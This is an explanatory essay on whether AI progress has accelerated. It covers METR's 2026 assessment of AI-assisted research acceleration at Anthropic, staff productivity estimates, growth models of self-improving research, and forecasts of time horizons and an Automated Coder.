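In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the approaches that worked more likely. This suits problems whose answers a computer can check, which would explain why the clearest accelerations are in mathematics and programming. It might also explain why progress seemed to pick up before September 2024, because developers could use reinforcement learning without teaching a model to write out long chains of reasoning. Some readers of the blogger's analysis suspected that Anthropic had done this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, which was unusually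 good at software. They guessed this from the model's strengths, without any account of how Anthropic trained it.

Reinforcement learning could also speed up progress for a while, since developers started with small budgets for it and could increase them quickly. If it used 1% as much computation as the rest of training, and developers raised that tenfold a year while the rest grew fourfold, it would catch up in about five years. After that, it could grow only as fast as the rest. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) warned that progress might slow once this happened.

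The catch-up may have gone much faster than in this example. In its notes, Epoch AI puts the computation used for reinforcement learning in OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at about 10% of the amount used in earlier training. For xAI's Grok 4, released that July, it assumes a figure between 10% and 100%. Yet the ECI shows no slowdown up to June 2026. Either other developers still had room to catch up, or growth in total computing and other improvements were enough to maintain the pace.

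Developers can improve a finished model's results immediately by letting it use more computation per answer, at a higher cost per question. A single increase raises performance once, and the rate of progress rises only if computation per answer keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was equivalent to using ten times as much computation in the main stage of training. If computation grows about fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, a tenfold gain equals about eleven months of ordinary progress. The ECI trends show a similar jump. The 4.7-point gap between the two trend lines in September 2024 equals about nine months of progress by non-reasoning models. Longer answers from reasoning models can't explain any acceleration before then.

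Better data could explain an earlier acceleration, because it helps all kinds of model. But steadily improving data would only have continued the existing trend, so for data to be the cause, it must have started improving faster in about 2024. Patel and Han's gain of about 1.5-fold a year is an average for 2019 to 2025, so it doesn't show whether the rate changed. They studied public collections of filtered web text, whereas companies also buy expert work and use models to write new training material. Patel and Han credit reinforcement learning with many of the gains of the past two years.

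The three causes may also reinforce one another. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of longer answers, and the successful answers can become training data for the next model. There may then be no unique way to divide the credit among the causes, as with the factory's new machine and new organisation.

The transformer was so important because its benefits grow with scale. If the same is true of reinforcement learning, it may cause a lasting acceleration rather than a jump, because steadily rising computing budgets would keep increasing its benefits. Forethought thinks its benefits probably do grow with scale. A model has to solve a problem occasionally before training can reinforce its successes, so the method hardly works on weak models, and small models seem to stop improving sooner than large ones. Forethought calls the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive, because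 nobody has measured reinforcement learning's gains across a wide range of scales, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer.

To measure how the benefit of reinforcement learning changes with model size, researchers would need to train base models of several sizes, apply different amounts of reinforcement learning to copies of each, and test every copy with short and long answers. A benefit that grew with size would suggest a lasting acceleration. The experiment would be expensive and difficult. Reinforcement learning comes at the end of training, so the result could depend on every earlier choice of data and method. Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning helps most on problems unlike those in training, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

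## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

AI companies now use language models for much of the work of building new ones, so AI may be speeding up its own development. People began to argue seriously about this in spring 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year on the AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend, equal to about five months of progress at the earlier rate. Anthropic attributed the gain to its human researchers, not to help from AI.

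Anthropic may also simply have trained a bigger model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models larger than Opus. The analysis gives no figure for the computation used to train recent models because its author could find no reliable estimates. If an unusually large training run caused the jump, progress might slow again once computation returned to its trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, raises the same possibility and adds that Mythos Preview is only one data point.

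The score may also be too high, because Anthropic might tune its models more closely to its own tests than to the ones Epoch AI uses. The writer Ramez Naam reportedly used Claude to convert the score to a comparable scale, but that conversion also needs checking because Claude is an Anthropic model.

Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only about one point above the old line. But a new model takes months to build, and Anthropic had probably done most of the work on Opus 4.7 before its researchers could get much help from Mythos Preview. The score is therefore weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview sped up research at the company.

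### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, figures for training computation, estimates of algorithmic progress, headcounts and staff surveys, and they held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

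METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Nearly all of that period came after the industry's 2024 speed-up, so this would be a second acceleration.

Press accounts give different ranges for the size of the acceleration, because METR estimated it in several ways:

| What METR estimated | Estimate | Range |
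|---|---|---|
| AECI growth since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times | 1.5–2.8 (95% interval) |
| The same comparison with other choices of analysis | – | 1.1–2.9 |
| The same comparison with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | – |
| METR's overall judgement of the true acceleration | about 2 times | 1.3–3 |

If Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its old rate, it made about two years of progress in one. At 1.1 times, its pace would barely have changed. The estimate depends heavily on the choices of analysis, as Lorica (2026) also stresses in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

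METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace is 25% faster than its pace in those years, its recent progress is about 1.5 times as fast as normal, not 1.9.

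The AECI consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it could exaggerate progress in work where success is harder to define. Anthropic's models are also nearing the maximum score on many of the index's tests. But METR found signs that the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models have become. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the research skills of public models are also getting harder to measure as they improve.

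Much of the evidence for a steeper trend comes from models that Anthropic has not released. METR calls three of these Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single step at Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. Anthropic estimated an acceleration of about 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer internal models.

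Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

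Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own, though he thinks it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions still prevent anyone else from examining the strongest evidence for METR's conclusions.

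### A jump or a steeper trend?

A one-off jump could account for part of METR's estimate. At the old rate, Anthropic's models gained 13.6 points in a year. Adding the 5.8-point Mythos Preview jump would bring that to 19.4 points, 1.4 times as much, with no change in the underlying rate. At 1.9 times the old rate, the models would gain about 26 points, or 12 more than at the old rate, so the jump would account for nearly half of the extra progress.

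METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump, but there could have been both a jump and a lasting acceleration. A forum commenter, dprkay (2026), replotted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. If the slope changes ten weeks after the first version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to use it, the new slope is 1.69 times the old one. These are one person's fits to a small number of noisy scores, so the exact figures don't mean much, but they suggest that the lasting acceleration could be noticeably smaller than METR's central estimate.

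The commenter also drew a separate line for models outside the Mythos family. These models have recently been gaining about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. They can't continue at that rate for long without overtaking the larger Mythos models. Anthropic may be training its smaller models on answers from Mythos models, in which case some of their progress is temporary catch-up.

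METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training computation did not cause the acceleration. METR had the company's own figures, which earlier analysts of Mythos Preview lacked, so this is substantial evidence against the main rival explanation. But it bears more directly on the slope than on the jump, because one model can use an unusually large share of a company's computation without changing how fast the total grows.

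### How much is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the present acceleration, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this figure. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2. The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. AI would add about 0.24 if the true pace is 1.3, and 1.6 if it is 3.

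The timing weakens the claim that AI started the acceleration. METR measures the faster growth from October 2025, but thinks that other causes probably played a large role in the last months of that year and that AI became the main cause later. This is possible, because AI could have sustained an acceleration that something else started. But METR's estimate of AI's share then depends on knowing how long the original causes lasted.

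Hiring is one possible explanation. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one of the two considered it the most important factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation that METR could describe only as a redacted non-AI factor, so readers can't judge how important it was or whether it still matters.

A comparison with other AI companies doesn't help much, because they use AI in their research too. If AI were speeding up research equally at every company, we would expect progress across the whole industry to accelerate. Epoch AI's index showed no such change up to June 2026. But Anthropic's newest internal models finished training after that date, and other companies may also have unreleased models that are better than their public ones.

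Anthropic could run its own experiment by taking AI away from randomly chosen research teams for a few weeks. The experiment would measure how much those teams depend on AI, but not how fast the company would progress without it. Teams used to AI would work badly at first, and they would still benefit from tools and results that other teams had produced with AI.

### What researchers report about their own productivity

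In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and a gain in one person's work doesn't fully carry over to a company's progress. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

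Anthropic's more formal surveys have had problems too. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, question framing and limited answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* offers a seemingly more objective measure, reporting that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to. It warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Because AI makes code easier to produce, engineers may write more of it for less important purposes, or use ten lines where they once used five.

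Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, thinks the figure is still informative. He assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, and calculates that coding assistants alone must then have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Every standard economic model he tried gave this result. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and the one about code quality seems especially doubtful.

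Until recently, Anthropic's own public estimate was lower than any of these. In its August risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga (2026). METR saw a private version of the report and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The estimates of 12 times and less than twice do not necessarily contradict each other, since the first is about individual workers and the second is about a company's research.

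### From faster researchers to faster progress

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster the researchers would have to be for AI to double the pace of progress. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

Models improve partly because developers use more training computation and partly because they find better algorithms. Suppose that computation contributes c to growth each year and algorithms contribute a. To double total growth while computation grows as before, algorithms have to contribute

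2(c + a) − c = c + 2a

Algorithms must now contribute 2 + c/a times as much as before, where c and a are the old contributions of computation and algorithms. They must improve three times as fast if the two used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if algorithms contributed twice as much as computation. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, because AI may not be responsible for the whole acceleration.

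Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour L and computation for experiments E are equally important, and the speed of algorithmic progress S is

S = (L × E)^½

If E doesn't change, labour has to increase fourfold to double S and ninefold to triple it. Faster progress also uses up the easier improvements sooner. Cotra therefore thinks that AI may now have to make researchers about ten times as fast. She means this as if each researcher could live through ten working days in one day, which would help more than a team of ten, because ten people get in each other's way.

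Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report. The match is less impressive than it looks, because her estimate could easily be several times higher or lower and the staff's estimates are very unreliable.

Her calculation can also be a reason for doubt. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* concludes that AI was very unlikely to be as useful to Anthropic yet as having all its employees work at four times their normal speed. That judgement was about an earlier model, but anyone who still finds a tenfold speed-up of researchers hard to believe should also doubt that AI has doubled the pace of progress, unless computation for experiments has grown faster too.

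Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably has. If AI helps researchers to produce more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computation to test them. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training, but that is separate from the computation used for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model with slightly different weights:

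S = L^0.55 × E^0.45

If AI doubles the effective labour and the company responds by doubling its computation for experiments, S doubles. Tripling S takes three times as much of both. When computation grows in step with labour, researchers need to be only two or three times as fast to double or triple S, rather than four to nine times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli divides that part according to the two exponents, giving 55% of it to AI and 45% to computation. AI's share of the whole acceleration therefore falls to 44%, and computation gets 36%.

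The staff comments METR collected support the idea that computation matters. One researcher described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". The calculation's main weakness is its assumption that extra computation always costs the same. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post, notes that the share attributed to AI would return to 80% if every doubling of computation made the next unit about 2.5 times as expensive. Anthropic would then have bought much less computation.

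Tadepalli and METR can also both be right, because AI's share of the speed-up depends on the counterfactual. If Anthropic had never had AI assistants, it would have had less reason to buy the extra computation, so both parts of the speed-up would disappear. In that sense, AI caused 80% of the acceleration. If a regulator limited computation for experiments but let Anthropic keep its AI assistants, only the part due to computation would disappear. Tadepalli's division is therefore useful for deciding what to regulate. But it isn't good evidence that AI was a minor cause unless Anthropic had planned to buy the same computation anyway, for example because its revenue was growing so fast.

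### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the pace may not keep rising. It will do so only if AI's help with research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, that help is currently only about 60% as strong as it needs to be.

This result may seem to conflict with METR's findings, but a feedback that can't sustain itself can still make progress much faster. In Jones's growth equation, research effort that grows at a rate n gives steady progress at a rate λn/β. If AI adds a feedback of strength ρ, the steady rate becomes

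λn/(β − ρ)

With ρ at 60% of β, this is 2.5 times the rate without feedback. Progress would speed up for a while, then stay at the faster rate as long as the number of people and the amount of computing power kept growing as before. If they stopped growing, progress would slow down. So a doubling at Anthropic is compatible with feedback well below the threshold.

Forethought has asked whether progress would accelerate without more computing power once AI can do all the research on AI software. The answer depends on the returns to software research, called r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress would accelerate if r is above 1. Forethought's central estimate in 2025 was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

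If r is 1.2, doubling the total research effort to date makes software about 2.3 times as efficient. The same computers can then run about 2.3 times as many AI researchers, so the next doubling of the total takes less time than the last. If r is 0.8, software becomes only about 1.7 times as efficient, so the number of AI researchers grows more slowly than the total research effort and each doubling takes longer. The estimate slightly favours a self-sustaining acceleration, but its range lies on both sides of the threshold of 1, so it does not rule out the alternative.

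METR learned that AI at Anthropic still speeds up research mainly by assisting people and can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers saw "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon. METR found no clear evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and isn't confident in that finding.

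Further data could show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on, since the pace should keep rising if the feedback is strong enough and level off otherwise. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have increased further in recent months. The commenter who replotted METR's data likewise suspects that Anthropic was improving about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. But a year of scores with wide margins of error is too little to tell whether the rise will continue.

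A related test in Anthropic's safety policy is whether progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and whether AI is a plausible reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the test for a dramatic acceleration, and Cotra believes it already has. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace in the coming weeks, including where it stands against this policy.

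## What does this mean for forecasts of transformative AI?

Even if AI progress has sped up, a forecaster still has to decide which past rate to extend, how long the recent pace will last, and how likely it is to change again. These choices can move a forecast by years. METR's public series of time horizons ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which METR estimated at 16 hours or more. Suppose we want to know when an AI will reach a time horizon of 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time human work.

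Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. METR's data support several doubling times, depending on the starting date and the tasks:

| Assumption | Months to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months, METR's original estimate for 2019 onwards | 49 |
| Doubling every 4 months, about the pace since 2023 | 28 |
| Doubling every 89 days, the pace since 2024 on the newer tasks | 20 |
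| A jump worth two doublings, then doubling every 4 months | 20 |
| Doubling every 4 months for another year, then every 7 months | 40 |

Forty-nine months from May 2026 is June 2030, and 20 months is January 2028. The jump saves eight months, which happens to give the same answer as the 89-day doubling time. Reaching a target seven doublings further away would take 48 months in total if there was a jump, but 41 if the rate became faster.

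Now suppose each year has a 20% chance of a trend break, which is equally likely to halve or double the four-month doubling time. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the break comes in the middle of a year and happens at most once.

| What happens | Chance | Months to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Progress speeds up in the first year | 10% | 17 |
| Progress speeds up in the second year | 8% | 23 |
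| No break in the first two years | 64% | 28 |
| Progress slows down in the second year | 8% | 38 |
| Progress slows down in the first year | 10% | 50 |

The single forecast of 28 months becomes a range from 17 to 50 months. The median is still 28, but the average rises to 29.5, because halving the pace adds more time than doubling it removes. Slower forecasts are even less certain, since a longer wait leaves more time for a break. At this rate of breaks, the chance of no break in 49 months is about 40%.

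The 20% is an assumption, and we have too little data to improve it much. If METR's series contains one real break in seven years, that is consistent with a yearly chance of a break anywhere from under 1% to over 50%.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, suggests Lindy's law as a default for people who don't understand what is driving a trend. The law's median guess is that a trend will last as long again as it already has. With the distribution he uses, a trend that is A years old has a chance of A/(A + x) of lasting at least another x years. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so it was seven years old and had a 22% chance of ending within two years.

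But the answer depends on which trend we mean. Exponential growth in time horizons was about seven years old, whereas the faster pace was only about two. The same rule gives the faster pace a 50% chance of ending within two years. The chance of ending within the first year is one in eight for the older trend and one in three for the newer one. The rule also assumes that we observe the trend at a random moment, but people pay most attention to a trend just after it has surprised them.

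### What a 2,000-hour horizon would mean

An AI with a 2,000-hour time horizon would not necessarily be transformative. METR (2026) warns that a time horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not how long an AI can work independently. An AI with a 50% time horizon of 2,000 hours would fail half the time on tasks of that length. If a project required success on five such tasks, and failures were independent, the AI would complete only about 3% of these projects.

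METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks that a program can score. A change on the scale of the industrial revolution would have to reach work that is harder to check, and companies would need time to reorganise, as factories did when they adopted electric motors. But transformative AI could arrive before the 2,000-hour mark if AI with a shorter horizon made research much faster.

Equal doublings of the time horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. The paper instead estimates this relationship from the data, and finds that tasks of 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of two minutes. Outside this range, difficulty rises fairly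 steadily. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

They don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. But many of the leading models of 2024 were in the easy range, so a doubling time that includes them may exaggerate how fast ability was improving. A forecaster who starts from a 16-hour time horizon should give more weight to progress beyond 30 minutes. Even then, the forecast is a long extrapolation, because METR has few tasks longer than a working day and none close to a working year.

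### Gradual or abrupt change

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, disagree about whether we can use a trend like this to anticipate transformative AI. Christiano set out his view in 2018, and they debated it online in September 2021.

Christiano expects the change to be gradual, though fast. He argues that before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, someone will be able to build a slightly worse one, which would already be very valuable. He therefore expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, far above anything in the historical record, so people would have several years of obvious warning. In a large field where many people are looking for improvements, most breakthroughs would be small relative to total progress, and forecasters could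 extend the trend without predicting each one.

Yudkowsky thinks small changes in a technology can have enormous effects. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's design, but far less than a tenth of the human impact on the world. He also points to the first nuclear reactor. A chain reaction dies out if every 1,000 neutrons lead to 999 in the next generation, but grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 generations if they lead to 1,001. He thinks regulation and slow adoption could keep the effects of weaker AI small, and economic growth could look ordinary until an AI crosses a similar threshold.

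Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build technology, so a large gain could appear suddenly once evolution began to favour the abilities involved. He argues that AI developers should find such gains earlier because they are trying to make every system useful. Yudkowsky answers that the human case still shows that a small change in design can bring very general intelligence, and that Christiano has no comparable evidence that AI will avoid such a change.

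To settle this, it would help to know whether AI has a threshold of this kind and how long each cycle of improvement takes. Crossing a threshold is only sudden if the cycles are short. A reactor that produces 1,001 neutrons for every 1,000 in the previous generation needs about 700 generations to double its output, but each generation lasts a fraction of a second. Training a new AI model takes months, so if AI improved itself only by training successors, people would probably have time to notice the acceleration. They would have much less time if an AI could improve itself without a long training run.

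Progress since 2021 looks more like Christiano's picture. Reasoning models brought a jump equal to about nine months of progress, and possibly a steeper trend, but no leap from weak AI to transformative AI. This is only modest evidence against Yudkowsky, because he also expects short-term trends to continue until AI reaches the threshold. Nobody has a measurement for AI like the atomic masses that hinted at the power of nuclear weapons. If Yudkowsky is right, the threshold could be at a time horizon of 50 hours or 50,000 hours, and nobody could tell which from METR's curve.

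### The curve or the story behind it

Some forecasters trust the trend in past progress more than any explanation of it. The causes people can name are usually only part of what drives progress, and it is hard to predict what will replace them. People who see one source of progress running out therefore tend to expect a slowdown too early.

Alexander gives two examples. United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, but they kept falling. The World Energy Outlook similarly predicted that yearly solar installations would stop growing, but they continued to rise. Farmer and Lafond's tests on 53 technologies also support extending trends, at least as a starting point.

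Extrapolating from trends can also fail. Anyone who extrapolated Spain's economic growth from before 2009 would have been badly wrong about the following decade. Memorable examples of trends that continued despite predictions of a slowdown may also be a biased sample, since correct predictions of a slowdown attract less attention once the slowdown is obvious.

It is very hard to tell from the curve alone when growth will end. Suppose a measure starts at 1 and doubles every year while it is far below its ceiling. After five years it reaches 31 if the ceiling is 1,000 and 32 if the ceiling is a million. After eight years the values are 204 and 256. METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5 is easily wide enough to hide such a difference.

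### An S-curve for time horizons

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data could already show a slowdown. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released between 2019 and November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had earlier placed it far in the future.

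Their curve fits the data closely, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured errors in minutes, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Measured in minutes, estimating 8 when the true horizon is 4 gives a squared error of 16, while estimating 200 when it is 160 gives 1,600, even though the second estimate is off by 25% and the first by 100%. A few recent models therefore largely determine the shape of the S-curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because each method minimises a different kind of error.

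The S-curve's forecast soon proved wrong. Such a curve bends at half its ceiling, and METR at the time estimated the horizons of the best models of mid-2025 at under two hours, so the ceiling had to be below four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had come out in November 2025, and METR estimated its horizon at 320 minutes. The wide margin of error left some doubt, but Mythos Preview's horizon of 16 hours or more removed it. Alexander reproduces another writer's chart comparing the next model to appear with the S-curve, and he ranks the paper first in his list of slowdowns that people predicted too early.

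Ge and colleagues also propose a second model, which deserves more attention. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the abilities of base models and one for reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. In the fitted model, base abilities began to level off in November 2024, and reasoning would begin to level off in June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's seven-month trend until July 2026, then flattens. METR's public series stopped too early to test this forecast. Epoch AI's index showed no slowdown up to June, and in November METR found faster progress at Anthropic. Both results count against a plateau, although they use different measures from the forecast.

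Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves must eventually flatten if no new ones appear. Suppose three methods each contribute one doubling a year. As they level off in turn, total progress falls from three doublings a year to two, then one, then none. As with older technologies, new methods must keep arriving to sustain the trend, but the proof doesn't show when they will stop. Ge and colleagues leave that question to specialists and accept that continued exponential growth is plausible. Their later version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, still claims that the inflection point has passed and calls for better ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

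### When the cause can run out

Knowing the cause of a speed-up improves a forecast most when we can measure how much of the cause is left. An epidemic must slow as it runs out of people to infect, and epidemiologists can estimate how many remain. For AI, forecasters can estimate how many data centres companies will build, but not how many new training methods researchers will find.

In May 2025 Epoch AI tried this kind of forecast for reasoning models. OpenAI had used ten times as much computation for o3's reasoning training as for o1's, and released o3 about four months after o1. If that pace continued, computation for reasoning training would soon catch up with total training computation, and could then grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year.

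According to Epoch's figures, DeepSeek-R1, which scored about as well as o1, used roughly 6 × 10²³ operations for reasoning training. The largest training runs used more than 10²⁶, or about 170 times as many. If reasoning computation grew tenfold every four months and total computation grew fourfold a year, the gap would close in about 11 months. Epoch concluded that growth in reasoning computation could slow within a year or so, and that progress in reasoning models might slow after that.

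The warning of a slowdown had two caveats. Progress could stall sooner if developers ran short of suitable problems, or continue if better data and algorithms had caused most of the gains. About a year after the warning, Epoch AI's index still showed no slowdown.

Early in 2026, other forecasters used the same reasoning to argue that the fast pace was temporary. They put the doubling time for 2024 and 2025 at three and a half months and expected it to return to seven during 2026 or 2027. Two years at the faster pace produce about seven doublings, compared with three and a half at the slower one. Reasoning models would therefore have caused a large jump over two years, leaving models with a roughly tenfold lead over the old trend that would then stop growing.

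So far, the evidence favours a longer-lasting speed-up. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview less than five months after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, and Mythos Preview's horizon was at least three times as long. But the forecast allowed for a slowdown as late as 2027, so it could still prove right.

### What Korzekwa expected

In 2022 Korzekwa described how AI would develop if it followed the patterns he saw in older technologies, though he thought it was unlikely to follow them closely. If it did, he expected important new methods to appear first in poor systems, which would then improve very quickly. The early reasoning models fit the prediction of fast improvement better than the prediction of a poor start. Epoch scores o1-mini at 136.6, above its trend for ordinary models at the time. Seven months later, o3 scored 147.1. But people had been prompting language models to reason step by step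 for years before o1. If we count those attempts as the start of the method, its first versions were much weaker.

Korzekwa also thought that progress was more likely to accelerate than stagnate before an important new method. The record on this is mixed, because the best score on Epoch's index barely moved for almost a year after GPT-4, then began rising again some months before the first reasoning models.

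He expected experts to disagree until the last moment about what was feasible. That has held up well, since researchers still draw opposite conclusions from METR's data. He added that the first version of an important AI capability might already be dangerous or strategically valuable if it came from a very large effort, such as a state project costing billions of dollars. Companies now spend that much, so the Manhattan Project may be a more useful comparison than the laser. His expectations are a reason to allow for rapid progress after a new method, but they include no rates or dates, so they don't forecast when it will come.

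### When the cause feeds on itself

A speed-up can also produce further speed-ups if AI helps to develop better AI. Even a small change from one doubling to the next then makes a large difference. Starting from a doubling time of four months, the wait is:

| Length of each doubling | Months for 7 doublings | Months for 14 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter than the last | 21 | 31 |
| Always the same | 28 | 56 |
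| 10% longer than the last | 38 | 112 |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers this one of the main weaknesses of forecasts based on time horizons. People disagree strongly about how much less time each doubling will take than the last. The group is trying to forecast the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

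In August 2026 the group therefore added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put current uplift at 2, its doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Other plausible inputs give quite different answers:

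| Uplift today | Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | Months to an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 21 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 33 |
| 4 | 5 months | 13 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 |

The target matters less, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds only about four months. The weak point is the estimate of uplift, which relies partly on surveys of Anthropic staff. Average uplift was 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another seven months later, but the first figure is the median for 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding assistant and the second is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time much longer than the two months these figures imply.

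The group also made forecasts from time horizons and from the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and used the same model of growth in computation and software. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views.

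The August update corrected an error that anyone extending a recent trend could make. The earlier model used today's pace of progress, which already includes AI's help, as the pace without AI, and then added AI's help again. Suppose progress is 15 points a year with AI and would be 12 without it, so AI makes progress 25% faster. A forecaster who makes this error adds 25% to 15 and gets almost 19. The new model also includes the time it takes to train an AI model before it can benefit from better software, which makes an extremely fast acceleration less likely.

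In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update brought the group's forecasts forward slightly, and the November update changed them again after METR's findings at Anthropic. The group also checks its forecasts by comparing events with *AI 2027*, a scenario that some of its members published in 2025. By August, progress was about 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

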